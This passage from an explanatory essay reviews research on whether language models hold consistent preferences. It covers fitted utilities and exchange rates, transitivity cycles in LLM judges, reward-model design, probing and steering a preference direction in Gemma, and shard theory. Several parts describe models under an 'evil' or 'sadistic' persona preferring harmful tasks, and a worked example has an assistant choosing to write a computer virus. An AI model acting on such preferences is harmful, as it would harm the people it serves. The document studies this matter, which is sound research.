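
The method of calculating exchange rates can also make small preferences look large. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If two countries have the same slope a, the number of lives in country 1 that match one life in country 2 is

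N = exp( (b_2 − b_1) / a )

With a slope of 0.5, a utility gap of 1.15 corresponds to a tenfold difference in lives. In the first version of the paper, one exchange rate between the wellbeing of different individuals was 6.4 × 10²¹, which no question about realistic quantities could confirm.

These rates are also consistent with one another by construction, because they all come from the same utilities. In the rat experiment, Gardner and colleagues measured the rate between each pair of flavours separately, so the rate between A and B multiplied by the rate between B and C could have differed from the rate between A and C. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the rat experiment in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make that person indifferent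 to exchanging one item for another. If the person would pay €50 for one item and €30 for another, the amount for the exchange should be €20. The models' answers departed from this rule enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. Because the questions were about a person's preferences, the answers do not show that a model's own choices lack a common currency.

### Later tests of consistency

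Repeating the forced choices with newer models gives similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus, using outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a utility function can describe a model's answers about outcomes without predicting what would motivate it in another task.

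*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises the same concern about hypothetical questions and offers models a choice between real tasks instead. It also finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences, so this pattern does not depend entirely on asking hypothetical questions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask models for both a decision and the probabilities behind it, then work out which costs would justify the decision. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes the coherence that Yamin, Tang and colleagues found as only moderate.

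A model's choices can fit a single ranking well overall and still depart from it systematically. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity in several models, including GPT-OSS 20B on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. All the models violated it more often than a single ranking with the same noise on every choice could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. The paper proposes that models draw on several rankings.

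The paper goes too far in treating its test as evidence against random utility models in general. The tenant who had seen flat C only in photographs violated strong transitivity because her estimate of C was noisier than her estimates of the other flats. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also allows such violations, because each outcome has its own noise. Block and Marschak showed that, for choices between pairs, picking one of several rankings at random each time is equivalent to a random utility model. The violations therefore rule out a single ranking with equal noise on every outcome, but they do not show that a language model has several evaluators.

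### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in these judgements. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared three models' answers to several hundred instructions in pairs, and the researchers averaged the results over the two orders in which each pair was shown. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles for 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were similarly good. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21 to 23 per cent, whichever models it judged.

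GPT-4-Turbo's pattern fits a noisy value, because noise reverses small differences more often than large ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suggest the model could not tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases. If a judge nearly always favours whichever answer comes first, averaging over the two orders gives every answer a score close to one half, so tiny differences decide the winner.

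Both judges ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a language model choose its most probable output, so repeating a prompt gives much the same answer. In people, repetition separates errors from stable preferences because the errors vary. A language model could make the same arbitrary error about a pair every time and so produce a perfect majority cycle, in which the three choice probabilities add up to 3. Researchers need to vary the prompt's wording and the order of the options to test whether a cycle is more than such an error.

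Xu and colleagues also measured departures from transitivity that do not form a cycle. Suppose a judge gives A an 80 per cent chance of being better than B, and B the same chance against C. If each answer had a fixed quality score and the log odds equalled the difference between the scores, the two odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, so A should have a 94 per cent chance against C. A judge that gave A only 70 per cent would still rank the answers consistently but would not fit these scores. The same calculation revealed the Amsterdam participant's cycle.

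When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, no cycles remained between the models being judged, so a cycle on one instruction need not produce a cycle in the overall ranking. They did find a few cycles between models when they used a single random order for each comparison.

Other judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 when judging long answers to questions. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reduce the problem with six prompt templates had limited success.

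Asking the judge to score each answer separately is more effective. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that comparing average scores is always transitive. Comparing whole distributions of scores can produce cycles, as the three dice did, but the paper found far fewer cycles this way than in direct comparisons of answers. GPT-4o's direct comparisons were less intransitive than Llama-3.1-8B's. Letting the judges reason before answering made their direct comparisons more accurate but also more intransitive, so fewer cycles do not always mean better judgement.

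### What the architecture allows

The same language model can thus be consistent when it scores answers and inconsistent when it compares them. Some networks cannot produce a cycle at all. To train an assistant from human feedback, developers often build a reward model, which gives each reply a single score r. They adjust it to predict people's choices between replies, usually with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

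A reward model that gives each option a fixed score cannot represent a cycle in the choices of the people who provide its training data. Suppose these people, like the tenant under pairwise normalization, choose E over F, F over G and G over E, each 76 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

A reward model's consistency therefore results from its design and does not show how many evaluators the network contains. One part might rank replies by helpfulness and another by safety, with the last layer adding up their outputs.

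A network that takes both options as input and scores the pair can represent a cycle of preferences without giving any option a value of its own. For example, it might place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and score each pair by the sine of the angle from the first option to the second. The scores for A against B, B against C and C against A are then all 0.87, and reversing a pair changes the sign. A language model that reads two options in one prompt can also do this kind of calculation, because its answer may depend on both.

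A linear probe can miss the difference. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the activity for a preferred reply minus the activity for a rejected one. This resembles the neurons that signal differences in value, but the result splits in the same way as Tversky's model with fixed weights:

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

Here w · h is the weighted sum the probe calculates. The probe scores each reply and subtracts one score from the other, so its success is not evidence of relative coding.

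An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) concluded that preference was "predominantly relational" in Ouro, a small language model, because a probe trained on pairs did much better than one trained on single replies. The current version withdraws this conclusion for the reason just given. In one variant of the model, the two probes picked the reply people preferred 61.9 and 61.1 per cent of the time.

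Networks trained by reinforcement learning may not store values for the options they choose between. During training, a separate critic often estimates how much reward to expect from the text so far, but developers do not need it once training ends. The remaining policy can pick the best action without storing what the others are worth. Hayden and Niv make a similar argument about animals.

### A preference direction in Gemma

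Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) carried out all three steps in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They let Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic, the correlations for that topic still averaged 0.83 and 0.87.

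The researchers tested whether the probe only recognised kinds of task by training a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about. The second probe predicted the utilities less well. The researchers then kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences, much as experimenters had changed rats' preferences by feeding them one flavour before offering them a choice. When Gemma had its usual instructions, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. The text encoder's probe scored harmful tasks lower in both cases.

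This is good evidence that the direction follows something closer to value than to topic. But the direction may not be specific to preference, since the same probe also separated true statements from false ones in both models. It could represent a more general kind of approval that would influence both choices between tasks and judgements of truth.

In Gemma, steering pushed the activity for one task along the direction and the activity for the other task against it. Varying the strength of the steering moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Steering along a random direction at the same strength had no effect. The weak currents that biased monkeys' choices between juices had a similar but much smaller effect.

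The same methods produced no comparable swing in Qwen, where the probe had predicted utilities even better. A direction that predicts choices may not control them, or the researchers may not have found the right way to steer that model. Even in Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment, where the best directions for detecting and steering a concept differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

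*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that a preference's log odds change almost linearly with the strength of a moderate push, but not when the push takes the activity too far from its normal range. Strong currents similarly disrupted the monkeys' choices.

Gilg and colleagues do not claim that their direction is the only one that tracks preferences. They found several perpendicular directions that also do, and removing or steering one might leave the others intact.

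The experiment also doesn't show whether the value the model gives an option depends on the alternatives. The probe was trained on tasks shown one at a time, and the steering changed the difference between two tasks, which would affect the choice whether the model compares values or compares the tasks directly. A better test would be to find a preference cycle that persists when the order and wording change and, as with neurons, compare the probe's score for option A when it appears beside B with its score when it appears beside C.

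Most language models process text from left to right, so in this test the activity for the first option cannot depend on a later one. If A comes first, a probe would find the same value for it beside any alternative, even in a model that only compares options. The same problem arises in experiments that show monkeys one offer at a time. Researchers should therefore put A second, once after B and once after C, and check whether its score changes enough to reverse its rank.

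### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems acquire values. According to the theory, reinforcement strengthens many separate drives, called shards, rather than giving an agent a single goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like those where it previously led to reward. A child who has often enjoyed juice might have a drive that pushes towards juice when some is nearby and has no effect at other times. A shard need not be an evaluator, because it may be unable to rank options that do not activate it.

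A successful scalar probe would not refute this theory. Suppose an assistant has one drive towards useful work and another against harm, and that each adds points to a task:

| Task | Useful work | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Answer a quiz question | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Write a computer virus | 9 | −8 | 1 |

Only the virus activates the drive against harm. Each task still has one total, so the assistant's choices are consistent. A linear probe could recover the totals if the network represents them. The probe would show that the drives share a common currency at that point in the network, but not how many drives there are.

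Now suppose that an evil persona switches off the drive against harm. The virus then has 9 points and ranks first. Under the usual instructions, the assistant will choose the program over the quiz and the quiz over the virus. Under the evil persona, it will choose the virus over the program. A researcher who combines these three choices will find a cycle, although the assistant ranks the tasks consistently in each context.

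Shard theory predicts that rankings will change between contexts, but an agent with a single evaluator could show the same change if the evaluator took the persona into account. A cycle within one context would not be decisive either, because it could be caused by drives whose strength depends on the pair of options, a threshold rule or an order effect. As the table shows, the absence of cycles would not count against the theory.

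Gilg and colleagues' results on personas bear on the theory more directly. Gemma's utilities under the evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. The probe trained on the usual persona still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. This prediction is weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation, but one would expect a negative correlation if the probe simply repeated the usual ranking. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the choices of all six other personas they tried.

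Gemma's personas therefore seem to share part of whatever turns preferences into choices. Several drives could feed into this part, or one evaluator could produce different results for different characters. The sharing was incomplete, and probes trained on one persona were biased towards that persona's preferences. In Qwen, the researchers found almost no transfer between the usual persona and a sadistic one they had created by retraining the model.

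Researchers would have to disable part of the network and see which preferences change to tell separate drives from a single evaluator. In the example above, disabling the drive against harm should raise the virus task's score to 9 points and leave the other two tasks at 6 and 4. The assistant would also have to still recognise viruses as harmful, or the researchers might have removed an attribute instead of a drive.
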